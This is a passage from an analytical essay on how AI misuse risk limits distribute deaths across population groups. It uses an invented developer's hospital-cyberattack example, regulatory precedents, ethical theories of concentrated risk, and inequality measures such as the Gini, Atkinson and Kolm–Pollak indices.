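Suppose the developer's system stays within every share and adds 10 expected deaths a year, which could fall on any of 100 million people. Collective risk is the expected harm added up over everyone, here 10 deaths a year. Individual risk is the yearly probability that misuse of the system kills a given person, or an average member of a given group. Across all 100 million people, it averages 1 in 10 million.

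Now suppose the 5 deaths in the cyber share all occur among 500,000 patients who depend on hospitals with badly protected computers. When ransomware locks a hospital's records and equipment, doctors may treat people late or with the wrong information, and some patients die. The other 5 deaths (3 biological, 1 chemical and 1 from the reserve) are spread evenly across the whole population, including the patients.

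| Group | People | Expected deaths a year | Individual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients of vulnerable hospitals | 500,000 | 5.025 | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Everyone else | 99.5 million | 4.975 | 1 in 20 million |
| Whole population | 100 million | 10 | 1 in 10 million |

The patients make up 0.5% of the population and suffer half the deaths. Their risk is 100 times the average and about 200 times everyone else's, yet the total is still 10, so the developer has met its limit.

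Dividing the limit by pathway can't reveal this. Let d<sub>ij</sub> be the expected deaths that pathway i causes in group j. For each pathway, the safety case checks a sum over all the groups:

d<sub>i1</sub> + d<sub>i2</sub> + … ≤ share of pathway i.

The individual risk in group j is a sum over all the pathways, divided by the number of people in the group, n<sub>j</sub>:

(d<sub>1j</sub> + d<sub>2j</sub> + …) / n<sub>j</sub>.

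Many different patterns of harm give the same pathway totals. With the shares fixed, the patients' risk could be anything from zero to 1 in 50,000, the risk if all 10 deaths were among them. Dividing the cyber share into public, vetted and stolen access doesn't help either, because those categories describe the attackers, not the people they hurt. If the developer listed attacks on hospitals as a separate pathway, it would see the 5 deaths, but it would still have to divide them by the number of patients and add those patients' risk from other pathways.

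The 1 in 100,000 figure applies to someone who is a patient all year. If everyone in the population spent equal time in these hospitals, about two days a year each, everyone would have the same yearly risk from cyberattacks, 1 in 20 million. But if the 500,000 are people with chronic illnesses who keep returning to the same hospitals, their risk reaches about 1 in 5,000 over two decades. The example assumes that the group consists of the same people each year.

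### How launch, nuclear and gas rules protect groups

US rocket launches must meet both a collective and an individual risk limit. The collective limit is 1 expected casualty (a death or serious injury) per 10,000 launches. Under eCFR's *Safety criteria*, no member of the public may face more than a 1-in-a-million chance of becoming a casualty. With the collective limit alone, an operator could put all of the allowed risk on one person. With both limits, an operator can use the whole collective allowance only if at least 100 people share the risk, because 100 times 1 in a million is 1 in 10,000.

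For people doing essential work for another organisation at or beside the launch site, the collective limit is twice the public's and the individual limit is ten times the public's. Operators must also protect against accidents that would be very harmful if they happened. One way to comply is to show that no reasonably foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.001 expected casualties. Operators must calculate this figure as if the failure had occurred, so they can't meet the threshold by arguing that failure is unlikely.

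These limits apply to each launch, so they don't cap anyone's yearly risk. Someone living near a site with 50 launches a year could face a yearly risk of 1 in 20,000 without any launch breaking the rules. An individual limit for each AI model would also leave a person's yearly risk uncapped. The public limits also don't distinguish between a school and a warehouse.

US nuclear regulators have paid more attention to where people live. In 1986, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted two numerical objectives. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) describes their history. For an average person within a mile of a plant's boundary, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For people within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than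 0.1% of the fatal cancer risk from all other causes. Because the objectives cover only people near the plant, a regulator can't meet them by averaging those people's risk with that of people hundreds of miles away.

The average risk depends heavily on the distance chosen. A 1983 version of the cancer objective covered everyone within 50 miles, an area 25 times as large as the area within 10 miles. If people lived at the same density throughout and nearly all the cancers occurred within 10 miles, using the larger area would make the average risk about 25 times smaller. Even the one-mile objective uses an average, so it could miss a few households with a much higher risk than their neighbours.

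The cancer objective limits the risk to individuals, although it looks like a limit on harm to the wider population. The NRC's advisory committee pointed out in 1985 that the objective doesn't depend on how many people the plant affects. The committee's 1980 proposal had included separate numerical limits for the most exposed individuals and for society, with the limit for society set in deaths per unit of electricity. The final policy stated its goal for society in words, without a numerical limit.

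A plant with more neighbours can therefore cause more deaths and still meet both objectives. In *Development of an Updated Societal-Risk Goal for Nuclear Power Safety*, Bier, Corradini and colleagues (2014) estimated how many people would have to leave their homes for at least a year after a severe accident at different US sites. Depending on the weather, they estimated that the same type of accident would displace 300,000 to 1 million people at a plant on the eastern seashore and 200 to 100,000 at one on a Midwestern lake. The objectives don't count this disruption. Two years after the Fukushima accident, about 150,000 evacuees still could not return home.

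Some rules for gas facilities give extra protection to places such as schools and hospitals. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Evaluation of Risk Acceptance Criteria for Transporting Hazardous Materials* (2020) describes NFPA 59A, a standard for liquefied natural gas plants. The standard does not restrict land use where the yearly individual risk of death is below 3 in 10 million. Between that level and 5 in 100,000, it allows most public places but not schools, nurseries, hospitals, nursing homes or jails. In slides by Quest, which seem to describe another edition, the standard excludes homes and offices where the risk is above 1 in 100,000, shopping centres and restaurants above 1 in a million, and churches, schools and hospitals above 3 in 10 million. New South Wales, Australia, also sets its strictest limits for hospitals and schools.

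Part of the reason for the stricter limits is that patients, children and prisoners can't get away quickly from a leak. For gas carried by rail, the Federal Railroad Administration's report recommends treating everyone as vulnerable where practicable, because a derailment happens so fast that being able to leave helps less. A developer should similarly ask why a cyberattack endangers a group before deciding who needs a stricter limit. For example, people on ventilators can't wait for a hospital to restore its computers, whether they are in a ward or at home, so a rule based on buildings would fail to protect those at home.

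An individual limit of this kind doesn't control the total. According to the report, the collective risk can be unacceptable even when the most exposed person's risk is low, if enough people are exposed. NFPA 59A therefore also uses a frequency-severity curve to limit how often accidents may occur, based on how many people they kill.

These limits would have very different effects on the invented developer. The table applies each one, and the UK nuclear regulator's upper limit for a member of the public, to the 500,000 patients.

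| Limit | Highest individual risk | Expected deaths a year it would allow among the patients |
|---|---|---|
| UK nuclear plants | 1 in 10,000 | 50 |
| Gas facilities, most public places | 1 in 20,000 | 25 |
| US launches, if there were one a year | 1 in a million | 0.5 |
| US nuclear plants, prompt death | 1 in 2 million | 0.25 |
| Gas facilities, hospitals and schools | 3 in 10 million | 0.15 |

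The 5 cyber deaths would meet the UK nuclear limit and the ordinary gas limit, but they are 33 times the gas standard's limit for hospitals. The launch figure is also slightly too generous, because that limit includes serious injuries. Regulators chose these numbers for hazards with a known location, without considering software. The precedents support having a second limit, but the developer still has to decide how strict it should be and why concentrated risk is objectionable.

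### Ethical views of concentrated risk

Koessler and colleagues observe that risk limits are based mainly on the principle of utility, which concerns overall harm and benefit, though a regulator can design the limits to include fairness. Whether it should do so depends on whether concentrated harm is worse than the same amount spread widely.

To compare the main views, suppose the developer could refuse more requests about hospital systems. This would cut cyber deaths among the patients from 5 to 1 a year. But some attackers would switch to other targets and cause 6 more deaths spread over the whole population, so the total would rise from 10 to 12. That would break the overall limit, but the question here is whether the change would otherwise be an improvement.

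On one view, only the total risk matters, not how it is divided among people. The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for this view in 1955. He assumed that individuals and society both choose consistently under risk, meaning that they maximise expected utility, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. He proved that society must then rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities. If every death counts the same, this sum depends only on the expected number of deaths. A risk of 1 in 100,000 for one patient is then as bad as a risk of 1 in 20 million for each of 200 people.

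Harsanyi also imagined someone choosing without knowing who they would turn out to be. In the example, this person would have a 0.5% chance of being one of the patients, who have a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying from cyberattacks. Multiplying the two gives a risk of 1 in 20 million, the same as if the 5 deaths were spread evenly. The person would have no reason to care that the deaths were concentrated among patients, and would reject the extra refusals because they would lead to two more deaths.

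Peter Diamond, another economist, objected in 1967. Put in terms of deaths, his point is that if one of two people has to die, tossing a coin is better than simply picking one, because it gives both people a chance. Harsanyi's theory treats the options as equally good, since exactly one person dies either way. The philosopher John Broome explained Diamond's intuition in his essay *Fairness* (1990). He argued that people with equal claims to a good should receive it equally, and that where this is impossible, an equal chance is a partial substitute. The patients have as strong a claim to protection from attack as anyone else, so leaving them with 200 times the risk is unfair. But Broome treats fairness as one consideration to weigh against others, so his account doesn't show that greater fairness is worth two extra deaths.

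Another view is that nobody may bear more than a set amount of risk, whatever the total. One defence comes from contractualism. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon argued that a principle must be justifiable to each person, which means comparing individuals' objections one at a time rather than adding them up. Johann Frick's *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) applied this to the risk each person faces before anyone knows who will be harmed. On this approach, a mass vaccination can be acceptable because it improves every child's prospects, even though its side effects will kill a few children.

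On Frick's approach, the patients have the strongest objection. Each of them faces an additional risk of 8 in a million without the extra refusals, which is over 130 times the additional 6 in 100 million that each member of the population faces with them. Frick's approach therefore supports the extra refusals even though two more people die. It would still support them if displaced attackers killed another 100 people a year, because that would add only 1 in a million to each person's risk. I find that hard to accept, and somebody who gives weight to individual objections can avoid it by also counting lives. Scanlon's own book supports the opposite conclusion, because it doesn't discount a person's objection just because the harm was unlikely. Anyone who dies therefore has the same objection, whether or not they were a patient, and Scanlon allows the number of people affected to break ties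 of this sort.

A fixed cap on individual risk is much simpler to apply, but it gives little guidance on trade-offs. Neither option would meet a cap of 1 in a million, because the extra refusals still leave the patients with a risk of about 2 in a million. The cap also gives the developer no reason to reduce anyone's risk below it.

A less rigid view is that harm to the worst-off counts for more. Suppose each patient's death has a weight of w and any other death has a weight of 1. The extra refusals prevent 4 patients' deaths and cause about 6 others, so they are worthwhile if 4w is greater than 6, or w is above about 1.5. Unlike a strict ban on adding harms together, this view allows enough harm to others to outweigh the benefit to the patients. But someone has to choose the weight and decide who is worst-off. That second decision is easy here because the patients are both ill and at higher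 risk. It would be harder if the vulnerable hospitals were expensive private clinics and the displaced attacks fell on poor neighbourhoods.

The last view concerns benefit and consent. The abstract of *Utility Functions for Equity and Public Risk* notes that in large projects such as power plants, a small group often bears the risk while a different group benefits. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), argued that people have a right not to be exposed to risk by others unless the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to their advantage.

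The death toll alone isn't enough to determine whether the patients' risk meets this condition. If their hospitals used the same AI system to diagnose illness and saved 20 of them a year, each patient would be safer with the system than without it. But a hospital that can't afford to repair its computers may also be slow to adopt AI, and most of the benefit would then go to people elsewhere. Even a net gain might not satisfy Hansson if the system placed most of the risk on the same people year after year.

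Actual consent is a more demanding condition. A patient who arrives by ambulance hasn't compared hospitals' software, and if the developer needed permission from all 100 million people, any one of them could block the release. Consent still affects how much risk people will tolerate. The Federal Railroad Administration's report cites an estimate that the public accepts voluntary risks about 1,000 times higher than involuntary ones. The higher launch risk limits for people working near the site fit this pattern, since those workers have at least chosen the job.

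### When equal risks make catastrophes more likely

In *Equity and Public Risk* (1980), Ralph Keeney showed that spreading risk more equally can conflict with avoiding large disasters.

Two plans can divide risk differently between the same two people. Under the unequal plan, one person will certainly die and the other is safe. Under the equal plan, each has an independent 50% risk of death. Two common measures, expected deaths (one) and average risk (50%), are the same under both plans. The equal plan is fairer, but it has a 25% chance that both people die and a 25% chance that neither does.

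Let B(k) be how bad it is for k people to die, with B(0) = 0. Anyone who prefers the equal plan must think that

½B(1) + ¼B(2) < B(1), and therefore B(2) < 2B(1).

Anyone who favours equal risks must treat two deaths at once as less than twice as bad as one. Someone who is averse to catastrophe thinks they are more than twice as bad, so no one can consistently hold both views. Keeney showed more generally that if a utility function depends on the number of deaths and favours equal risks, it must be risk-prone. Anyone who uses it must therefore prefer a gamble between very few and very many deaths to a known number of deaths equal to the gamble's average.

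The result depends on judging outcomes only by the number of deaths. A person can consistently value equal risks as a separate good and also dislike catastrophes, but they still have to choose between the plans. Keeney and Winkler (1985), in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, moved toward this view by distinguishing the fairness of the risks beforehand from the fairness of the deaths that result. The distinction matters because outcomes can be equal and terrible, as when both people die. Fishburn (1984), in *Equity Axioms for Public Risks*, examined six possible fairness conditions for two people and worked out which of them are compatible.

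The 25% chance of two deaths also assumes that the two people's risks are independent. In every row of the following table, each person has a 50% risk of dying, but the chance that both die ranges from zero to 50%.

| How the two risks are linked | Nobody dies | One person dies | Both die |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coin toss decides which of them dies | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| The risks are independent | 25% | 50% | 25% |
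| One event kills both or neither | 50% | 0% | 50% |

In Diamond's example, a coin toss gives two people equal risks without making it possible for both to die. Equalizing risks therefore doesn't always increase the chance of catastrophe.

*Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* (1982), an early test of people's preferences, compared the certain death of one unidentified person among N people with an independent 1/N risk of death for each of them. In a large population, the independent risks leave about a 37% chance that nobody dies and a 26% chance that two or more people do. Most respondents showed aversion to catastrophe rather than a preference for equity. However, if the unidentified victim is equally likely to be anyone, each person's risk beforehand is 1/N in both cases, so choosing the certain death doesn't sacrifice equality. The finding therefore doesn't show that most people would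 accept unequal risks to avoid a catastrophe.

Deaths from attacks are rarely independent, because a single attack can kill many people. If the 500,000 patients faced independent risks, about 5 would die in a typical year, and the chance of 20 or more deaths would be only 1 in 3 million. If instead all their hospitals used the same supplier, and each year there was a 1% chance of an attack on it that would kill 500 patients, each patient's risk would still be 1 in 100,000. Because individual risk is the same in both cases, limiting it is no substitute for an exceedance limit.

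If an attack would kill 500 people regardless of who they were, spreading the risk over a larger population could make risks more equal without making disasters more severe. But Keeney's conflict can reappear when the developer moves allowance between pathways, even though the running example doesn't require independence. Moving 1 death a year from the cyber share to the biological share would reduce the patients' cyber risk from 10 in a million to 8 in a million and add only 1 in 100 million to everyone's biological risk. Risks would be more equal and the total unchanged. But since each successful biological attack kills 1,000 people, the yearly chance of such an attack would rise from 0.3% to 0.4%.

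### The case against a group limit

A separate limit on deaths among the patients could increase total deaths. Suppose the developer has enough staff for only one new project. A filter for attacks on hospitals would prevent 2 deaths a year among the patients, while better account checks would prevent 3 deaths a year from biological and chemical misuse, spread across the whole population. Without a group limit, the developer would choose the account checks and reduce the total from 10 to 7. If it had to keep deaths among the patients to about 3, it would have to build the filter, and the total would be 8. The group limit would spread deaths more evenly, but one more person would die each year. The people who die because of the limit are hard to identify, but their deaths are as real as the patients' deaths.

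Under the cost curves used for the least-cost rule, keeping the patients' cyber risk to 1 in a million could also be expensive, because it would mean cutting the cyber share from 5 deaths to 0.5. Even if the developer reallocated the spare 4.5 deaths to the other pathways in the cheapest way, the cost of safeguards would rise by 42%, from 20.2 to 28.7. The reallocation would also increase the biological share from 3 deaths to about 6.4, more than doubling the chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people.

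Protective measures can themselves cause harm. Bier and colleagues cite an estimate that the evacuation around Fukushima killed more people than cancer from the radiation eventually will. They point out that a regulator could meet almost any cancer goal by moving enough people away. A hospital could likewise reduce its exposure to cyberattack by disconnecting its computers and turning away ambulances, but this might kill more patients than the attackers would. If the developer refused more questions about hospital systems, it would also hinder the hospitals' own security staff.

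Choosing which groups to assess is also a problem. Everyone belongs to countless groups, and a developer that looks hard enough will always find one with an unusually high risk. The developer can pick groups that pass if the choice is left to it, while the best-organised groups may get the most protection if campaigners choose.

The most important reply is that the group limit would add to the overall limit, not replace it. A plan that protects patients but adds 12 deaths a year would still fail the overall limit of 10. The group limit can stop the developer from choosing the lowest total available, as in the choice between the filter and the account checks. The developer also doesn't have to transfer the patients' unused allowance to biology. If it leaves the other shares unchanged, the safeguards cost 31.8 and the total falls to 5.5 deaths a year, including the reserve. The danger of a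 larger biological share comes from insisting on using the whole limit to minimize cost.

The loss of one life a year in the staffing example is harder to answer. Someone who thinks that only the total matters should reject the group limit there, and showing that the total is still below 10 doesn't refute them. Supporters of the limit have to argue that fairness to the patients justifies the loss. I think it sometimes does. With the account checks, each patient would keep an added risk of 4 in a million so that everyone's biological and chemical risk could fall by 3 in 100 million. But the fairness argument weakens as more other lives are lost, so a group limit shouldn't be absolute at every level of risk.

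The developer should count the side effects of protection, as it should for any safeguard. If disconnecting a hospital's computers kills patients, the comparison should include those deaths. A group limit also doesn't require the developer to refuse more requests. Paying for hospitals to repair their systems may protect patients better and leave the model more useful to everyone else.

Regulators already choose which groups to protect by identifying a reason for their exposure. The NRC protects people near a reactor because radiation is strongest there, and the gas standard protects people who can't leave quickly. This criterion includes patients who depend on badly protected hospitals but excludes a group assembled after the fact from people who happened to die.

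The Federal Railroad Administration's report suggests a way to limit the cost. For most people, it would accept a risk below 3 in 10 million automatically and reject one above 5 in 100,000. Between those limits, a regulator could accept the risk if the operator showed that reducing it further wasn't economically feasible. The patients' risk of 1 in 100,000 is within this range, so the developer would have to show why it couldn't reasonably reduce the risk further. For hospitals, however, the report would treat any risk above 3 in 10 million as unacceptable. Applying that limit would allow only 0.15 expected deaths a year among the patients and would roughly triple the cost of the developer's cyber safeguards. A developer that wants to apply the more flexible rule to patients should have to persuade an outside reviewer to allow it.

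## Checking how the risk falls on different groups

In the hospital example, the developer keeps within every share of its limit while 500,000 patients face an added risk of about 1 in 100,000 a year, 100 times the average. To find groups like this, the developer needs a separate check with six steps:

1. Choose the groups, and record the reason for each, before estimating anyone's risk.
2. Build a table with a row for each pathway and a column for each group, and enter the expected deaths in every cell.
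3. Add up each column and divide by the number of people in the group to get their individual risk.
4. Compare that risk with a cap and with the average for the whole population.
5. Vary the uncertain inputs and see whether any group crosses the cap.
6. If a group fails, change the division or the safeguards and repeat the check.

Sheriff and Maguire (2013), in *Ranking Distributions of Environmental Outcomes Across Population Groups*, similarly recommend that environmental regulators ask how a harm falls on different groups now, how it would fall under each option, and whether each option makes things better or worse for vulnerable groups.

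### Choosing the groups

The developer should choose groups before seeing who has died, because chance alone will make some groups look badly treated. If each person in 1,000 groups of 1,000 has the same added risk of death of 1 in a million a year, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them dies from it in a given year. That person's group then has a death rate of 1 in 1,000, a thousand times the true risk, and anyone who picked groups after the deaths would pick that one.

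If the system adds 10 expected deaths a year, a group of more than 10 million people can't have an average risk above 1 in a million, even if all the deaths occur in it. With a cap of 1 in a million, the developer should therefore look for smaller groups whose situation exposes them to harm.

Averaging over a large group can also hide a high risk to a smaller group within it. If the developer merged the 500,000 patients with 9.5 million people who live near their hospitals, the new group would have 5.5 expected deaths a year and an individual risk of 0.55 in a million. It would pass the cap, though no patient would be safer. The 2017 WannaCry attack on Britain's National Health Service had a similar pattern. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found no significant change in total activity across all hospital trusts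 in the week of the attack, but the infected hospitals admitted about 6% fewer patients a day.

Very small groups cause the opposite difficulty. For 1,000 people on home ventilators, an annual cap of 1 in a million allows one death in 1,000 years, so death records could not show whether the cap is being met. The developer has to estimate the group's risk from its causes: how many attacks to expect, how often an attack would cut off these people's care, and how often losing care would kill them. The developer can pool the group with other people who have the same kind of exposure, but not with people who merely live nearby.

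Groups can also overlap. Suppose 100,000 of the patients live in rural areas and are twice as likely as the others to die in an attack. Their yearly risk from cyberattacks is then 1 in 60,000, compared with 1 in 120,000 for urban patients. The developer can check rural patients and all patients against the cap separately, but adding the two groups would count rural patients' deaths twice. To calculate a total, it should add groups that don't overlap, such as rural patients, urban patients and everyone else.

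Some evidence supports checking the risk to rural patients separately. *What happens to rural hospitals during a ransomware attack* reports that admissions fell by similar amounts in the first week of an attack, 14.7% at rural hospitals and 16.9% at urban ones. But the nearest hospital still working normally was four to seven times as far away for rural patients, according to *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a review of published research and social media posts. A similar disruption could therefore harm rural patients more.

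### Filling in the table

For the hospital example, the table looks like this.

| Expected deaths a year | Patients of vulnerable hospitals | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 0.015 | 2.985 | 3 |
| Cyber | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Chemical | 0.005 | 0.995 | 1 |
| Reserve | 0.005 | 0.995 | 1 |
| All pathways | 5.025 | 4.975 | 10 |
| Individual risk, per million people | 10.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

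The patients' risk is ten times a cap of 1 in a million. Even if the cyber estimate were ten times too high, their risk would still exceed the cap, at 1.05 in a million. But a real developer would need evidence for the assumptions that all cyber deaths are among the patients and that the other deaths are spread evenly.

The best numbers for the hospital column come from Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. In *Hacked to Pieces?*, Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026) linked a database of ransomware attacks to patients' insurance claims. Among patients already in hospital when an attack began, in-hospital deaths rose by 34–38%. Neprash's team estimated that attacks killed 69 to 76 Medicare patients between 2016 and 2021, about one a month, according to Straw and colleagues.

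An earlier working paper, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay's *Hacked to Pieces?*, describes the design and covers 74 attacks on 163 hospitals. The team compared patients who were in an attacked hospital when staff discovered the attack with patients who had left in the previous five weeks. They made the same comparison at hospitals elsewhere in the state that had not been attacked, and took the difference between the two results as the attack's effect. The in-hospital death rate rose by 0.77 percentage points, or about a fifth, just short of conventional statistical significance. When the team instead used hospitals that were attacked later as the comparison, the rise was 1.2 points, or 36%.

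If the published estimate covers the same 163 hospitals, it comes to a little under half a death per hospital attacked. The 5 cyber deaths in the example would then correspond to about 11 extra hospitals attacked each year, or fewer if the developer also counted deaths outside Medicare. The developer can compare that figure with attack reports. However, the working paper found no matching rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge. Attacks may have brought some deaths forward by only a few weeks, or the data may have been too noisy to show a lasting effect.

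Some patients fared much worse than the average. Deaths in hospital rose by 36–55% in the 31 most disruptive attacks. Among Black patients, they rose by 62–73% across all attacks, though estimates for part of a sample are less certain than those for the whole. Straw and colleagues also report larger effects for patients in intensive care and those with several illnesses. In the example of the invented developer, if the sickest 50,000 patients suffered 4 of the 5 cyber deaths, their risk would be 8 in 100,000, eight times the risk for the whole group.

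The developer may also have drawn the group's boundary in the wrong place. Dameff, Tully and colleagues (2023), in *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, studied 19,857 visits to two emergency departments next to a healthcare organisation that was under attack for a month. More ambulances arrived, waits grew longer and more patients left without being seen. Straw and colleagues cite another study of neighbouring hospitals, where survival with good brain function after a cardiac arrest outside hospital fell from 40% to 4.5%. McGlave and colleagues found no rise in deaths among patients admitted to neighbouring hospitals, but an average over all admissions could miss harm to the few patients for whom a delay of minutes is dangerous. The developer should add a column for emergency patients at nearby hospitals rather than leave them in "everyone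 else".

For the biological row, past pandemics don't reliably show which groups would be most at risk. COVID-19 was far deadlier for old people, while the 1918 influenza killed unusually many young adults. Poverty can also raise the risk, through crowded housing, work that people can't do from home and poor access to treatment. The developer can still put an upper bound on a group's risk. If all 3 biological deaths were among the oldest 10 million people, their risk from that pathway would be only 0.3 in a million. But 1 million care-home residents would exceed the cap if they accounted for more than about a third of the biological deaths, so the developer should check them as a separate group.

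Bounds also help with missing data. If the developer can't tell who would suffer one of the 5 cyber deaths, the patients' total lies between 4.025 and 5.025, and the developer should compare the higher figure with the cap. Leaving the cell blank would count the missing death as zero. Relying on one kind of record can also leave out whole groups. Straw and colleagues found 132 distinct harms in 59 published studies and 184 more in posts on Reddit. The studies mostly described emergency, surgical and cancer patients, while harms in psychiatry, neurology and obstetrics appeared more often on Reddit. Because these are counts of reports, the developer can use them to identify groups to add, but not to estimate how likely anyone is to die.

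### Measures of unequal risk

The highest group risk, here about 10 in a million, is the simplest measure and the one to compare with a cap. It doesn't depend on how many people face that risk or on anyone else's risk. The ratio of that risk to the average, here about 100, shows how unevenly the risk is spread. But the ratio can be the same for a serious risk and a trivial one, and it falls if everyone else's risk rises.

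The Gini coefficient summarises inequality across the whole population. It is zero when everyone has the same risk and approaches 1 when one person in a large population bears all of it. With two groups, it equals the higher-risk group's share of the harm minus its share of the population. For the patients, that is 0.5025 − 0.005, or about 0.50. The Gini would also be 0.50 if half the population shared all the harm equally, but then 50 million people would each have a risk of 0.2 in a million and nobody would be near the cap.

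The Gini also depends on how people are grouped. Sheriff and Maguire point out that if an analyst gives everyone their group's average, using fewer groups can by itself lower measured inequality. With only one group, the Gini is always zero.

Levy, Chemerynski and Tuchmann (2006), in *Incorporating concepts of inequality and inequity into health benefits analysis*, compared several inequality measures for use with pollution and preferred the Atkinson index, which economists developed for incomes. Analysts choose how much weight the index gives to inequality, and can repeat the calculation with other values to see whether the choice changes the decision. They can also separate the inequality within groups from the inequality between them, which the Gini index usually doesn't allow.

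The original formula causes problems when applied to harms because it gives the most weight to people with low values, who are the worst-off when the value is income but the safest when it is risk. Cox's *Why Income Inequality Indexes Do Not Apply to Health Risks* (2012) rejected using income measures for risk as neither logically coherent nor necessarily ethically desirable. Sheriff and Maguire, in *Health Risk, Inequality Indexes, and Environmental Justice* (2020), accept some of the criticism but repair the formula.

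Their approach starts from a hypothetical equal risk, E. If everyone had the risk E, the result would be exactly as bad as the actual, unequal distribution. Let x<sub>n</sub> be person n's risk, N the number of people and a the strength of the objection to inequality. The Atkinson version for harms is then

E = [(1/N) Σ x<sub>n</sub><sup>1+a</sup>]<sup>1/(1+a)</sup>.

When a is zero, E is the average risk. As a grows, the highest risks count for more. The index is E divided by the average risk, minus 1.

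A second version, named after the economists Serge-Christophe Kolm and Robert Pollak, is

E = (1/k) ln[(1/N) Σ e<sup>kx<sub>n</sub></sup>],

where k is again the strength of the objection. Its index is E minus the average, so it measures absolute gaps in risk. The Atkinson index measures proportional gaps, so it treats two people with risks of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 5,000 as exactly as unequal as two with risks of 100% and 20%. Cox found that unsatisfactory, and for risks of death it is.

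The next table applies both versions to the hospital example, using Sheriff and Maguire's rule for matching k to a. It expresses E as the number of evenly spread deaths that would be as bad as the actual 10. It also shows how much more weight each version gives to a small increase in a patient's risk than to the same increase in anyone else's.

| Strength of objection (a) | Atkinson: equivalent deaths | Atkinson: weight on a patient | Kolm–Pollak: equivalent deaths | Kolm–Pollak: weight on a patient |
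|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 17.5 | 3.8 | 11.5 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 31 | 14 | 13.5 | 2.7 |
| 0.75 | 49 | 53 | 16.4 | 4.4 |

These values of a are common in studies of income, but here they lead to very different judgements. With a at 0.75, the Atkinson version implies that 10 deaths concentrated in this way are as bad as 49 spread evenly. Few people who chose 0.75 because economists often use it would realise that this puts a weight of 53 on the patients. The developer could instead choose the weight directly, using what analysts call distributional weights. If each patient's death counts three times, the 10 expected deaths become about 20. A weight of 3 is hard to defend, but at least a reviewer can see it and dispute it.

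Sheriff and Maguire prefer the Kolm–Pollak version partly because it ranks options the same way whether an analyst uses chances of death or chances of survival. Other measures can be very sensitive to that choice. In the hospital example, the Gini is 0.50 for chances of death and 0.00000005 for chances of survival. *Comparing Distributions of Environmental Outcomes for Regulatory Environmental Justice Analysis* likens the survival calculation to measuring inequality among billionaires whose wealth differs by a few dollars.

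Sheriff and Maguire tried the method on US limits for formaldehyde, a chemical in pressed wood that can cause cancer. Before the rule, the average risk of fatal cancer was 1.43 in a million for Hispanic people and 1.14 for white people. Adjusting for inequality within each group raised these to 1.58 and 1.26. The adjusted risks fell to 1.51 and 1.21 under the proposed rule, and to 1.32 and 1.08 under a stricter alternative. Both options reduced the risk for both groups and narrowed the gap between them. Native Americans had a lower maximum risk and less variation in risk than white people, but their adjusted risk was higher because their average was higher. A developer comparing only the maximum risks would have ranked white people as the group at greater risk.

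A developer with only a few groups should first report each group's size and individual risk, since a reader can understand both without choosing a formula. The indices are more useful for comparing several possible divisions among many groups.

### Changing the division

A cap of 1 in a million per patient per year limits expected deaths among the 500,000 patients to 0.5 a year from all causes. The biological, chemical and reserve entries already add 0.025, so the cyber share has to fall from 5 to 0.475, slightly below the 0.5 that the same cap would allow if it applied only to cyber risk.

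The table compares leaving the freed allowance unused with moving it to the other two pathways at the lowest cost. If the developer moves it, those pathways expose the patients to slightly more risk, so the cyber share must fall slightly further, to 0.45.

| | Original division | Cyber share cut, allowance unused | Cyber share cut, allowance moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological share | 3 | 3 | 6.4 |
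| Cyber share | 5 | 0.475 | 0.45 |
| Chemical share | 1 | 1 | 2.1 |
| Total, including reserve of 1 | 10 | 5.475 | 10 |
| Patients' risk, per million | 10.05 | 1 | 1 |
| Everyone else's risk, per million | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.095 |
| Patients' risk relative to average | 100 | 18 | 10 |
| Gini | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.045 |
| Atkinson equivalent deaths (a = 0.5) | 31 | 6.4 | 10.6 |
| Cost of safeguards | 20.2 | 32.0 | 29.2 |

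Moving the allowance saves 2.8 in safeguard costs and halves the Gini, from 0.09 to 0.045, but it makes no patient safer. Inequality falls only because everyone else's risk nearly doubles, and 4.5 more people die in an average year. Levy and colleagues call this "leveling down" and think it would rarely make sense for anyone who also cares about total harm. A developer that reported only the Gini or the ratio to the average would make the worse option look fairer. The Atkinson equivalent avoids this error because it also rises with the number of deaths.

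The saving also looks poor by the developer's own standards. In the original division, the developer was willing to pay 1 to prevent one more expected death. At that rate, 4.5 extra deaths outweigh a saving of 2.8. Moving the allowance could also make a different group fail the check. With a biological share of 6.4, a group of 1 million care-home residents would exceed the cap if it suffered more than about 15% of the biological deaths, compared with about a third before the change.

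Cutting the cyber share without moving the allowance costs 11.8 more than the original division, a large increase for one group. A cap of 3 in a million would achieve most of the reduction for about half the extra cost, with a cyber share of 1.475 and a total cost of 26.4. Reducing the patients' risk from 3 in a million to 1 would cost another 5.7. A developer that can't afford the stricter cap at once could reach it in stages, but should state the dates in advance.

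The developer could also make each attack less deadly by paying hospitals to prepare. If better backups and practice at working without computers halved the deaths from every successful attack on a hospital, the developer could meet the same cap with less restrictive safeguards and save 3.5. The payments would be worthwhile if they came to less than that. The saving depends on hospitals using the money to prepare, which the developer would have to check.

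Fairness doesn't always cost more. Levy, Wilson and Zwack (2007), in *Quantifying the Efficiency and Equity Implications of Power Plant Air Pollution Control*, modelled ways to cut emissions from 425 US power plants by three-quarters. The options prevented between 17,000 and 21,000 early deaths a year, and those that saved more lives generally also reduced inequality more, because many of the plants where controls did the most good were in areas with dirty air. For the invented developer, fairness does cost more, because the group at highest risk depends on the pathway that is most expensive to protect.

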